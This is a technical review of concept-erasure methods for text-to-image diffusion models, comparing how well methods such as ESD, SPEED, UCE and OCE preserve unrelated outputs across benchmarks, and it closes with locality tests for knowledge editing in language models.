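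For nudity they wanted the wider effect, because many of the prompts that produce nude images never mention it. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts known to elicit inappropriate images, the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. On the benchmark's sexual prompts, two automatic classifiers gave an average probability of unsafe content of 0.35 for the original model and 0.16 for ESD-u at $\eta=1$. ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, erased less even at three times the strength, with an average of 0.23 at $\eta=3$.

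The wider effect also made the models worse at drawing objects that were not targeted. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to make ten models, each with one object class erased, and had an image classifier identify the objects in the generated images. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class, and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the nine other classes. Erasing the French horn reduced accuracy for the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. When the target was nudity, raising the edit's strength, $\eta$, from 1 to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

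### A constraint on the empty-prompt prediction

*All but One* starts from the guidance formula. If the aim is to change what "nudity" means to the model, only the guidance term for that prompt needs to change. Hong and colleagues therefore pose a constrained problem: make the new guidance term for the target $c$ match the old guidance term for a replacement $c'$, subject to

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)=\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)\quad\text{for every }x_t\text{ and every step }t .$$

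A neural network can't satisfy this exactly by gradient descent, so they replace the constraint with a penalty of weight $\lambda$. With the same guidance scale $\gamma$ for both concepts, as in their experiments, the loss is

$$\big\|\gamma\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)]\big)-\gamma\big(\epsilon^*(x_t,c')-\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)\big)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)\big\|^2 .$$

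The symbol sg is a stop-gradient, which treats the quantity inside it as a constant when computing the weight update. Without it, training could reduce the first term by moving the empty-prompt prediction, because that term depends only on the difference between the two predictions. Even with the stop-gradient, an update intended to change $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)$ also moves $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$, because the two predictions share weights. The penalty counteracts this movement.

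Hong and colleagues also explain why they use two terms. The gap between the old guided prediction for the replacement and the new guided prediction for the target is the sum of an unconditional part and a guidance part. A single loss on the whole gap could reach zero because the two parts cancelled each other. The model would then respond to the target prompt exactly as intended, but its drifted prior would spoil its outputs for other prompts. Penalising each part separately prevents this cancellation.

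The penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the penalty's gradient is zero until some drift has occurred. The constraint covers every possible $x_t$, while the penalty covers only the noisy pictures that come up in training, all of which come from generating the target concept with a correction applied. Training never applies the penalty to the empty-prompt prediction on a partly denoised picture of a dog, for example. The loss also has no term for unrelated prompts, so if the prediction for "a legislator" drifts while the empty-prompt prediction stays fixed, guidance multiplies that drift by 7.5.

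For nudity, the researchers built the replacement from the model's own predictions. They added a correction to the old guidance term, pointing away from "sexual" and towards "bikini" and "pants". They kept only the largest 5% of values in each direction to disturb the model as little as possible. They trained the final linear layer of each attention block and did not change the weights that determine where each word affects the image. Training took 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for ESD.

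### What the penalty achieved

Hong and colleagues compared their method with ESD and three other methods of the time. SDD trains the model to respond to the target prompt as it does to the empty prompt, Ablating maps the target to a broader concept, and Forget-Me-Not suppresses attention to the target word. All five erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Model | Nudity score | SSIM | CLIP score | FID | KID |
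|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | – | 0.2765 | 13.59 | 0.00479 |
| *All but One* | 0.33 | 0.762 | 0.2762 | 13.19 | 0.00447 |
| Ablating | 0.45 | 0.657 | 0.2756 | 13.68 | 0.00478 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.66 | 0.476 | 0.2732 | 13.78 | 0.00496 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 | 0.2677 | 14.11 | 0.00499 |
| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 | 0.2619 | 14.27 | 0.00421 |

The nudity score is the confidence of NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. FID here compares the generated pictures with real photographs from MS-COCO, so even the original model scores well above zero. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) is a related measure, and lower is better for both. SSIM (structural similarity) compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Hong and colleagues computed it on pictures of 1,000 random objects, each generated before and after the edit from the same starting noise.

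SSIM is the most informative column for collateral damage because it is the only one that compares each picture with its own earlier version. ESD has the best KID in the table and the worst SSIM, which means its pictures resembled real photographs about as well as before but differed from the originals. *All but One* kept much more of the original layout, and its CLIP score hardly changed.

*All but One* also erased much less than ESD or SDD. Its nudity score of 0.33 was about half the original score, while ESD's was 0.04. But it beat Ablating and Forget-Me-Not on both erasure and SSIM, so weak erasure doesn't fully explain its high SSIM. The table can't show how much of the result is due to the penalty, because it has no comparison with ESD at equal erasure and the methods also differ in which layers they train, for how long and towards what target.

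An ablation of $\lambda$ comes closer to answering that. Hong and colleagues retrained the model with several values and found that SSIM rose clearly once $\lambda$ exceeded 1 and then levelled off, while erasure weakened. They show this only in charts and sample pictures, and they don't measure the drift in the empty-prompt prediction. They also report the setting for the nudity experiment inconsistently, as $\lambda=5$ in the main text and $\lambda=1$ in the supplement, and elsewhere they describe 1.5 as too strong.

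Hong and colleagues' most telling result comes from setting $\lambda$ to zero. They added noise to a real photograph containing nudity and had the edited model denoise it, and the nudity disappeared even with the empty prompt. They present this "purification" as a useful feature, but it is also evidence of interference. Their published algorithm does not remove the stop-gradient when $\lambda$ is zero, so the erasure apparently affected the empty-prompt prediction through the shared weights alone. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but it is consistent with the derivative formula.

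The method worked less well on painting styles. It either erased most of them together or, with a stronger constraint, hardly erased the target. Keeping the empty-prompt prediction fixed does not guarantee that an edit can remove Van Gogh's style without also removing similar ones.

### Taking the prior from another model

If shared weights cause the interference, one remedy is to compute the two predictions with different networks. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues did this for models that other researchers had fine-tuned for new tasks. They first measured the damage by generating 5,000 pictures without a prompt from each model and computing the Inception Score, which is higher for varied pictures that a classifier recognises with confidence. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 14.1. Three models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion scored lower: Zero-1-to-3, which draws an object from a new angle, scored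 9.1; InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures on instruction, 5.9; and Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations on a picture, 2.7.

The remedy needs no training. With $\theta$ for the fine-tuned model and $\psi$ for the base model, each denoising step uses

$$\epsilon_\psi(x_t,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\psi(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The fine-tuned model handles the condition, and the base model supplies the prior.

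| Fine-tuned model | Measure | Own prior | Base model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-1-to-3 | LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.163 |
| Versatile Diffusion | FID (lower is better) | 8.38 | 6.68 |
| DiT, scenes | FID | 17.12 | 14.51 |
| DiT, food | FID | 18.31 | 17.67 |
| DiT, Caltech101 objects | FID | 24.05 | 24.15 |
| InstructPix2Pix | Image Reward (higher is better) | −0.510 | −0.460 |

LPIPS measures how different the generated view looks from the true one. Image Reward uses a model to estimate which pictures people would prefer. DiT is a transformer that generates pictures from category labels. The researchers fine-tuned it themselves on three datasets, and they attribute the lack of improvement on Caltech101 to that dataset's small size, which let the model learn an adequate prior during fine-tuning. The substitution also improved seven of nine measures for DynamiCrafter, a model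 that animates still pictures.

The results at different guidance scales offer a partial check on the amplification formula. For Versatile Diffusion, substituting the prior of Stable Diffusion v1.4 lowered FID by 2.3 points at a scale of 2.5 and by 8.7 points at 7.5. The weight on the empty-prompt error, $\gamma-1$, rises from 1.5 to 6.5 over the same range, so both grow roughly fourfold. FID is not a linear measure of error, so the match may be a coincidence. For Zero-1-to-3, the benefit did not grow with the scale. LPIPS improved by 0.022 at a scale of 3 and by 0.017 at 8.

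Ordinary fine-tuning can damage the prior, and a prior from another model can repair some of the harm to prompted pictures. In these experiments, which are about picture quality, the original prior was not always the best one. Stable Diffusion v2.1 improved Zero-1-to-3 more than v1.4 did, although Zero-1-to-3 descends from v1.4. Versatile Diffusion did best with the prior of PixArt-α, which has a different architecture and an Inception Score of only 9.2.

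Phunyaphibarn and colleagues tested no safety edit, and their remedy may not work unchanged for one. An erasure may shift the prompted and unprompted predictions in similar ways, in which case substituting the original prior would remove a helpful cancellation. The operator would also have to keep the original model, which can still draw the erased concept, so the remedy would be a poor way to publish safe weights. Running two models also roughly doubled memory use for Zero-1-to-3, from 4.9 to 10.1 gigabytes. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found smaller benefits for ControlNet and GLIGEN, which add new conditions through adapters and degrade the prior less.

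In *Image is All You Need to Empower Large-scale Diffusion Models*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues take the separation further. They wanted Stable Diffusion to specialise in a domain such as faces without forgetting how to follow prompts, so they trained a separate copy on the domain's pictures and left the original untouched. At each step, the original supplies both the empty-prompt prediction and the response to the prompt, and the copy only shifts the result towards the domain. Their method had an FID of 6.57 against the face dataset (lower is better), compared with 12.37 for plain fine-tuning. It scored 0.89 on whether requested features such as glasses appeared, compared with 0.24. They illustrated the specific benefit of the original prior only with sample pictures, and they didn't test a safety edit either.

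### Changing the prior on purpose

All of these methods aim to preserve the model's old prior, but that prior includes the unwanted concept. An edit that leaves the prior exactly as it was can make the model avoid nudity when a prompt asks for it, but the model will still generate nude images from an empty prompt as often as it did before.

In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated pictures for "naked woman" in 50 steps, switching partway through from guided to purely unconditional (empty-prompt) prediction. Switching after only five guided steps could still produce explicit nudity. The unconditional prediction receives no text, but it does receive the half-finished picture and tends to complete it. An unchanged prior can therefore finish a nude picture once something has started it. If an edit completely erased the prompted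 response, the prior would have no such picture to finish, so the risk comes from prompts that the erasure missed.

Their method trains the prediction for the target prompt much as ESD does and adds a separate loss on the empty-prompt prediction, whose target is

$$\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)-\lambda_1\big[\epsilon^*(x_t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

With $\lambda_1=0$, this is the old prediction, as in Hong and colleagues' penalty. Zhang and colleagues instead increase $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 0.02 over the denoising steps, which moves the prior slightly away from the concept. They compare the options quantitatively in an ablation on nudity.

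| Empty-prompt prediction | Nudity removed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss on it | 92.2% | 57.3% | 14.1 |
| Held at its old value | 93.6% | 54.9% | 13.5 |
| Moved slightly away from nudity | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| Moved 100 times as far | 97.2% | 33.4% | 23.0 |

"Attack success" is the share of algorithmically optimised prompts that succeeded in bringing the concept back. FID again compares the pictures with real photographs. Holding the prior in place did better than ignoring it on all three measures, which is the clearest numerical support for the penalty in these experiments. Moving the prior slightly erased more but lost the gain in FID, and moving it a long way badly damaged ordinary pictures. However, the differences among the first three rows are small, and Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. The loss on the empty-prompt prediction has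 a weight of only 0.0001, so it is a little surprising that it matters at all. Making the weight ten times larger did strengthen the effect, cutting attack success to 30.1% and raising FID to 16.3.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, change the prior much more deliberately. To erase Van Gogh's style, they took 100 pictures in that style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same content and layout. They then added noise to a Van Gogh picture and computed which noise prediction would lead from there to the realistic version. With $z^{\text{ref}}$ for the realistic picture in compressed form, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture $z_t$, that prediction is

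$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}.$$

Separate losses with equal weight train the prompted and empty-prompt predictions towards this target. Another loss keeps the model's predictions for noised versions of the realistic pictures unchanged, sometimes with the prompt and sometimes without. The empty-prompt prediction therefore has to change when the half-finished picture looks like a Van Gogh and stay the same otherwise. This is more precise than holding the prior fixed everywhere, and is possible because the prior depends on the picture.

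After the edit, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in none of the pictures generated from prompts that requested it, down from 76%. On everyday captions, FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 and the CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 26.5. Xiang and colleagues' own text-free attack recovered the style in 60% of trials with ESD and in none with *VisualErase*. The two methods differ in training data, target and trained layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the empty-prompt loss. FID measures distance from real photographs, not how far ordinary pictures moved from their earlier versions. ESD looked harmless on the same kind of measure even though its SSIM was 0.231.

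## Benchmarks of projection-based concept erasure in image models

Training the two predictions with separate losses takes hundreds of gradient steps for each concept. Closed-form erasure instead solves one equation per weight matrix, and can remove 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion in about five seconds. But the equation controls only what the matrices output for listed inputs, and the rest of the network then turns those outputs into the finished picture. Benchmarks are needed to measure how much this control affects the picture.

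### How an edit reaches the empty prompt

The usual baseline is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes a target such as "Snoopy", a replacement such as "dog" and a list of concepts to retain, and applies the weighted least-squares formula to the cross-attention matrices. With a single target key $k_1$, the output for any key $k$ changes by

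$$\Delta k = s(k)\,R,\qquad s(k)=\alpha\,k_1^\top\big(\alpha k_1k_1^\top+\beta K_0K_0^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k .$$

$R$ is the change required for the target, here the step from Snoopy's old output to the dog's. Every output therefore moves along the same line, and only the distance $s(k)$ depends on the input. The empty prompt's vectors pass through the same matrices, so their outputs also move along this line unless $s(k)$ is zero. Guidance then carries the shift into images of other concepts.

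The start-of-text token that opens every prompt has the same problem. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the start-of-text token has the same vector in every prompt. An edit that changes the output for that vector can change every image the model generates.

### What SPEED protects

Li and colleagues' SPEED replaces UCE's penalty with a projection onto the null space of the retained concepts. Their list of artistic styles has 1,734 entries, probably too many to leave an exact null space, so SPEED shortens it.

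It first computes the edit that would erase the target with no protection at all. It then measures how far this edit would move each retained concept, and drops the concepts that would move less than average. For one target, the squared movement works out as

$$\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}k_0\|^2=\frac{\|R\|^2\,(k_1^\top k_0)^2}{(1+\|k_1\|^2)^2},$$

so the filter simply keeps the concepts whose text vectors have the largest inner products with the target's, whether positive or negative.

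SPEED then adds ten variations of each surviving concept. Plain random noise tends to turn a text vector into one that matches no sensible picture, so SPEED keeps only the part of the noise along the direction that least affects the weight matrix's output. It then filters the results again.

The last addition is an equality constraint, $\Delta P K_2=0$, where the columns of $K_2$ are the vectors for the empty prompt and the opening marker. Unlike a projector with a cut-off, this constraint holds exactly.

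SPEED edits only the value matrices. When Li and colleagues tried to erase Van Gogh's style by editing the keys alone, the CLIP score for his style fell only from 28.75 to 27.67. Editing both matrices erased about as much as editing the values alone (26.24 against 26.29), but raised the average FID for four other artists from 29.35 to 42.02.

### The Van Gogh ablation

If drift in the empty-prompt prediction were the main cause of collateral damage, fixing it should remove most of the damage. Li and colleagues added the parts of SPEED one at a time.

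| Version | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, four other artists | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection alone | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| With the empty prompt and opening marker fixed | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| With the filter as well | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| With random variations as well | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| With directed variations instead (full SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |

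The constraint that fixes the empty prompt accounts for 2.26 of the 21.08 points by which FID fell for the other artists, or about a tenth. The filter accounts for 10.15 points and the directed variations for 8.67. These shares might differ if the parts were added in another order, and nobody tested the full method without the constraint. The list of 1,734 styles may also have already protected most of what the empty prompt has in common with other text.

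Still, the guidance formula gives a reason to expect a modest gain, because fixing the empty prompt does not correct errors in the prediction for "Picasso" itself. The filter and the variations target those errors.

The benefit of the directed variations is harder to explain. They all differ from the originals along a single direction, so they can add at most one dimension to the protected span. However, ten near-copies of a concept raise its eigenvalues, which lifts more directions above the cut-off. This makes the projector stricter, which may explain some of the gain. But a stricter projector would normally weaken the erasure, and here the erasure became slightly stronger.

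### What the filter leaves unprotected

Dropping a concept from the list removes that concept's guarantee. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that the edit would barely affect the dropped concepts, but they judge this using the unprotected edit, not the one they apply.

The example with three weights shows how the two can differ. The matrix is $(1,2,3)$, the target key is $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and its output has to fall from 3 to 0. If the retained keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(-0.8,0,0.6)$, the second is at right angles to the target, so the unprotected edit doesn't change its output and the filter drops it. The projected edit that protects the first key is $(0,0,-3.75)$, and it changes the dropped key's output from 1 to $-1.25$. Keeping that key on the list would have made the edit impossible, because the target is a linear combination of the two retained keys.

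How often this happens with real text vectors is unknown, but the charts in Li and colleagues' ablation fit the pattern. Using the average as the filter's threshold worked best, at least for Van Gogh. A looser filter, which kept more concepts, weakened the erasure and raised FID for the other artists. A stricter filter strengthened the erasure but also raised FID, because it left too much unprotected.

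### Rotating the weights instead

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that the problem is adding anything to the weights. An added matrix changes the lengths and directions of the weight matrix's columns and the angles between them, all at once. Their method, OCE, instead multiplies the weight matrix by a rotation $Q$, which turns all the columns together and preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

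Their evidence is a small experiment on pictures of a cat. Halving the cross-attention weights made little difference. Rotating each column separately ruined the pictures, but rotating all the columns together by a small amount changed what the model drew for "cat". They conclude that the columns' directions carry meaning and that the angles between columns maintain general picture quality.

This is thin support for rejecting additive edits. Any rotation is also an addition, since $QW = W + (Q-I)W$, and small additions change angles only slightly. The shared rotation in the experiment preserved every angle and still changed the cat, so preserving angles does not by itself preserve any particular concept. OCE has to protect concepts in another way, and it uses the same kind of penalty as UCE. In its simplest form it solves

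$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\|QWK_1-V_1\|^2+\|QWK_0-WK_0\|^2 .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has the closed-form solution $Q=AB^\top$, where $A\Sigma B^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $M=V_1(WK_1)^\top+WK_0(WK_0)^\top$.

Rotations preserve distances, so $Q$ cannot merge two concepts by leaving the output for "dog" in place and moving the output for "Snoopy" onto it. OCE must therefore compromise, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that its images may fall somewhere between the target and the replacement. For many targets, they relax the goal by discouraging the rotated targets from lying outside the space that the replacements span, rather than matching each name to its replacement.

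OCE builds part of its penalty on retained inputs from the tokens of about 30,000 MS-COCO captions. Without that part, FID on ordinary captions rose from 18.33 to 22.76 after the erasure of 100 celebrities. The captions for the main FID tests come from the same 30,000, which makes those tests easier for OCE.

In tests on ten classes of everyday objects, a classifier still recognised the erased object in an average of 2.7% of pictures after editing with OCE, compared with 12.8% for SPEED and 13.5% for UCE. All three methods kept accuracy on the other nine classes above 98%. In tests on artistic styles, OCE removed Picasso's style most thoroughly of the eight methods tested, but its FID on ordinary captions was worse, at 8.57, compared with 7.52 for SPEED and 7.65 for UCE.

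There is also an unexplained conflict with SPEED. OCE edits only the key matrices, but Li and colleagues had found that this was not enough to erase Van Gogh. They used SPEED's additive edit, so editing the keys alone may be enough with a rotation, but Sun and colleagues report no comparison with rotated value matrices.

### Erasing 100 celebrities

Both groups ran the largest common test, which erases 100 celebrities at once and tries to retain another 100. They generated about 500 pictures of each set of celebrities from five prompts, such as "a portrait of [name]", and counted how often the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face classifier, identified the right person. The baselines include MACE, which trains a small add-on for each concept and merges them all into the weights, and RECE, which adds rounds of adversarial editing to a UCE-style edit.

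| Method | Erased, Li | Retained, Li | Caption FID, Li | Erased, Sun | Retained, Sun | Caption FID, Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.18% | 89.66% | – | 99.17% | 97.51% | – |
| UCE | 0.00% | 20.92% | 185.46 | 58.67% | 76.79% | 28.07 |
| RECE | 2.43% | 23.71% | 177.57 | 0.00% | 21.78% | 140.08 |
| MACE | 4.80% | 80.20% | 50.41 | 8.02% | 91.60% | 20.92 |
| SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 44.97 | 5.21% | 92.67% | 18.40 |
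| OCE | – | – | – | 3.44% | 94.42% | 18.33 |

In Li and colleagues' run, SPEED lost about four points of accuracy on the retained celebrities, MACE lost nine and UCE lost 69. UCE's edited model had largely stopped working, since its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.53 to 13.49. The methods are much closer when the target is a single concept. After the Snoopy edit, FID for Pikachu was 16.81 with SPEED and 19.06 with UCE. When Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were also erased, Pikachu's FID was 21.40 with SPEED and 29.20 with UCE.

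The 100 retained celebrities in the test are the same people on the list of names that SPEED is given to protect, so the test provides little evidence about unlisted celebrities. Lack of room can't explain SPEED's remaining loss, because a hundred names occupy at most 100 of the text vectors' 768 dimensions, leaving at least 668 free. One likely cause is the filter, which drops the names that would move less than average. Another is that SPEED represents each person by one vector, although a prompt contains several tokens. Separate accuracy figures for the dropped and kept names would help to identify the cause.

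### The same test run by different authors

The two runs differ most on UCE. In one, it erased everyone and destroyed the model, while in the other, more than half of the celebrities it was meant to erase were still recognisable. Both groups say they used the official default settings. UCE has weights for erasure and preservation, so it can produce either result. A fair comparison would vary these weights and plot the whole trade-off, which neither group did for UCE.

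The unedited model scored 89.66% in one run and 97.51% in the other, although both used the same names, prompts and detector. This gap of almost eight points is larger than SPEED's lead over MACE, which was 5.3 points in the SPEED team's run and 1.1 points in the run by Sun and colleagues. OCE leads SPEED by 1.75 points. With 500 pictures per group, and assuming the pictures are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

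Tuning could also explain the gap between OCE and SPEED. Sun and colleagues chose OCE's erasure weight separately for 10, 50 and 100 celebrities, but ran the other methods at their default settings. On the 100-celebrity test, other OCE settings gave retained accuracies between 89.57% and 94.49%, a range wider than the gap between the two methods.

The two sets of results may not be independent where they agree. In the nudity benchmark, Sun and colleagues probably copied nine rows of figures for earlier methods from Li and colleagues, since the figures match digit for digit.

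A third group found a much smaller difference between UCE and MACE. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together. Accuracy on retained celebrities was 73.6% with UCE and 78.5% with MACE. They also found that the model got worse at drawing a "person" as they erased more celebrities, even though they had not targeted that word. The other benchmarks do not measure this effect.

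Their remedy uses the null-space idea during training. The weight change is a product $AB$, and they freeze $B$ so that it returns zero for the text vectors of the parent concept, such as "person". Training can then change $A$ without affecting those vectors. The CLIP score for parent concepts rose from 25.19 with ordinary training to 26.21. But freezing a random $B$ gave 26.08, so most of the gain came from restricting the update rather than from choosing which directions to protect. A later step merges the separate updates by least squares, so the protection is no longer exact.

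Researchers who propose an erasure method choose which concepts to erase, protect and test, as well as the settings for every competing method. Their benchmarks can show that the method works under those choices, but not how a competitor would perform with equally careful tuning or what happens to untested concepts. Independent audits are better suited to assessing both.

### Subtracting the concept while the model runs

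A weight edit applies the same change whatever the prompt. AdaVD, which Yuan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the value vectors during generation, so the change can depend on the prompt. As Upman and colleagues describe it, AdaVD records the value vector $t$ that the target produces at each token position and subtracts that component from the current value $v$:

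$$v' = v-\delta\,\frac{t^\top v}{t^\top t}\,t .$$

The gate $\delta$ is close to zero when $v$ and $t$ point in different directions and rises as they align. The method skips the opening marker.

The gate probably explains much of why these methods do so little damage to other concepts. Li and colleagues tested a gate of this general kind in SPM, which scales its add-on according to how closely the prompt resembles the target. After the erasure of Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, SPM had an FID of 37.51 for Pikachu with the gate and 66.15 without it. With any such method, however, someone who has the model's files can run it with the adjustment switched off.

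Upman and colleagues argue that $t$ mixes what is peculiar to Snoopy with what all cartoon characters share. Their method, CARE, records the value vectors of a few retained concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$, usually six of them, and subtracts along a different direction:

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t ,$$

where $M$ is the number of retained concepts. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the retained concepts share. A very large $\gamma$ gives AdaVD again, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the method removes only the part of $t$ that lies outside the span of the retained concepts.

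Suppose the target value is $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and the only retained value is $(1,0,0)$. With the gate fully open, AdaVD removes the target completely and moves the retained value by 0.6. CARE protects what the two concepts share by leaving some of it in the target, so with $\gamma=0.5$ it moves the retained value by only 0.24, but 39% of the target's length remains.

When Upman and colleagues erased only Snoopy, CARE beat AdaVD on erasure and on all five retained concepts. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again did better on the retained concepts, lowering FID from 9.34 to 7.47 for SpongeBob and from 6.43 to 5.34 for the legislator. But it was less effective at erasing Mickey. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.57 in the unedited model to 22.55 under CARE and 19.93 under AdaVD, so CARE achieved only about 60% of AdaVD's reduction. Mickey was just as hard to erase when they added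 SpongeBob to the targets.

The parameter $\gamma$ has most of its effect over a narrow range, although Upman and colleagues describe it as a gradual control over the balance between erasing and preserving. When they erased the actor Bruce Lee, his CLIP score fell from 30.01 at $\gamma=0.10$, close to the unedited model's, to 17.19 at $\gamma=0.20$, then barely changed as $\gamma$ rose to 1.

The choice of retained concepts also affects the results. When Bruce Lee was erased, retaining closely related concepts gave the worst results of the four kinds tested, with weaker erasure (22.88) and more damage to pictures of Tom Cruise. SPEED's filter favours such closely related concepts. This doesn't show that the filter is wrong, because the methods differ in many other ways and the test used one target and one bystander.

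The comparison with AdaVD has two weaknesses. Upman and colleagues copied the AdaVD figures in their main tables from the AdaVD paper and did not rerun the method. Also, in their full results for the Snoopy edit, SpongeBob's CLIP score drops from 27.30 to 22.74, whereas AdaVD left it at 27.25. SpongeBob's FID was only 7.42, so either the images changed in a way that FID did not capture or the CLIP figure is wrong. An error seems more likely, because the score was 27.24 after they erased Snoopy and Mickey together.

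### Newer architectures

Nearly all of these numbers come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is now an old and small model. SPEED also includes tests on the larger SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3, but shows only sample pictures. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that closed-form methods are less effective on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its method repeats a closed-form update that also sets 80–90% of the cross-attention weights to zero, which confines the concept to fewer dimensions.

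Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux have no separate cross-attention matrices to rewrite. Fan and colleagues report that applying UCE, MACE or ESD to such models leaves "concept residue", meaning that the target only partly disappears.

OCE erased nudity less effectively on Flux than on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Sun and colleagues edited some of Flux's embedding layers and measured how often prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, still produced nudity. OCE cut the rate from 98% to 5% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but only from 93% to 43% on Flux, where UCE left it at 56%. OCE also disturbed ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 26.29 compared with 30.41 for UCE and 55.43 for ESD.

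Other researchers have redesigned the projection for these models. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) adapts AdaVD to Flux. Swapping the value vectors between two prompts turned a cat into a dog, while swapping the keys changed little, so keys and values seem to have different roles in shared attention too. The method also removes part of the velocity along the direction that separates the target from its replacement. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) erases celebrities, styles and nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux using a single steering vector, without training. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports erasure within seconds on Stable Diffusion and on a flow-matching model, the same family as Flux.

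Newer models can also draw several named characters in one scene, but the usual tests examine each erased concept in a separate picture. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) built a benchmark of 28,000 prompts for Flux in which two or three targets appear together. On scenes with two characters, MACE adapted to Flux had an erasure success rate of 29%, and EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, had 4%.

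Their own method reached 55%. It trains a separate erasure for each concept and compares each edited model's velocity with the original's at every step. The differences concentrate where the target appears in the picture, so the method uses each edited model only in that region and the original everywhere else. This limits each edit to part of the picture, rather than to certain directions in the text vectors as a null-space projection does.

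## Locality tests of knowledge editing in language models

Researchers can check an edit to an image model by comparing images generated from the same input before and after the edit, while for a language model they compare answers. Most tests on language models concern knowledge editing, in which researchers change one stored fact, such as the country a town lies in, and then check whether other facts stay the same.

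### How an editor changes one fact

CounterFact, a standard benchmark, contains 21,919 false statements for editing methods to write into a model. One places Acolman, a municipality in Mexico, in Poland. Locate-then-edit methods begin by finding the layers that supply the answer. While the model processes "Acolman Municipality is located in the country of", researchers add random noise to its internal states so that it no longer predicts "Mexico", then restore the original states a few at a time. They edit the layers whose restored states bring the answer back. In Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8.

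The editor then records the key, which is the vector that enters the layer's second feed-forward matrix at the last token of "Acolman Municipality". Gradient descent finds a value that would make "Poland" likely, and the last step changes the matrix so that the key returns this value. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this for one fact at a time with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which they introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). With $k$ for the key, $r$ for the required change in the value and $C$ for the covariance of keys from ordinary text, ROME adds

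$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k$ gives exactly $r$, so the edited matrix returns the new value for that key. The inverse of $C$ makes the edit act less on the directions that ordinary text uses most. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) showed that the method also works on a model without attention layers.

MEMIT, from the same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the weighted least-squares edit over several layers, so it can write thousands of facts at once. It still edits each fact in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

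### What the scores count

CounterFact studies report three main scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer ("Poland") is more probable than the old one ("Mexico") for the original prompt.
- Generality is the same share for rephrased prompts, some of which have unrelated text in front.
- Specificity is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which the correct answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer.

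Neighbourhood prompts ask about other subjects that share the old answer. Acolman has ten, including "Guadalajara is located in the country of" and "Chichen Itza, in". (The list isn't clean. One prompt asks about the 1960 Summer Olympics, which took place in Rome.)

Specificity is a weak test of locality because it compares only two answers. If the edit made the model place Guadalajara in Brazil, the prompt would still count as a success as long as the model rated "Mexico" more likely than "Poland". A model that chose between the two at random would score about 50, so a score near 50 can mean that the model has stopped working. An editor that does nothing scores very well. In *EvoEdit*'s longest test, GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, had the best specificity (89.20), but its efficacy was 7.83, about the same as for an unedited model.

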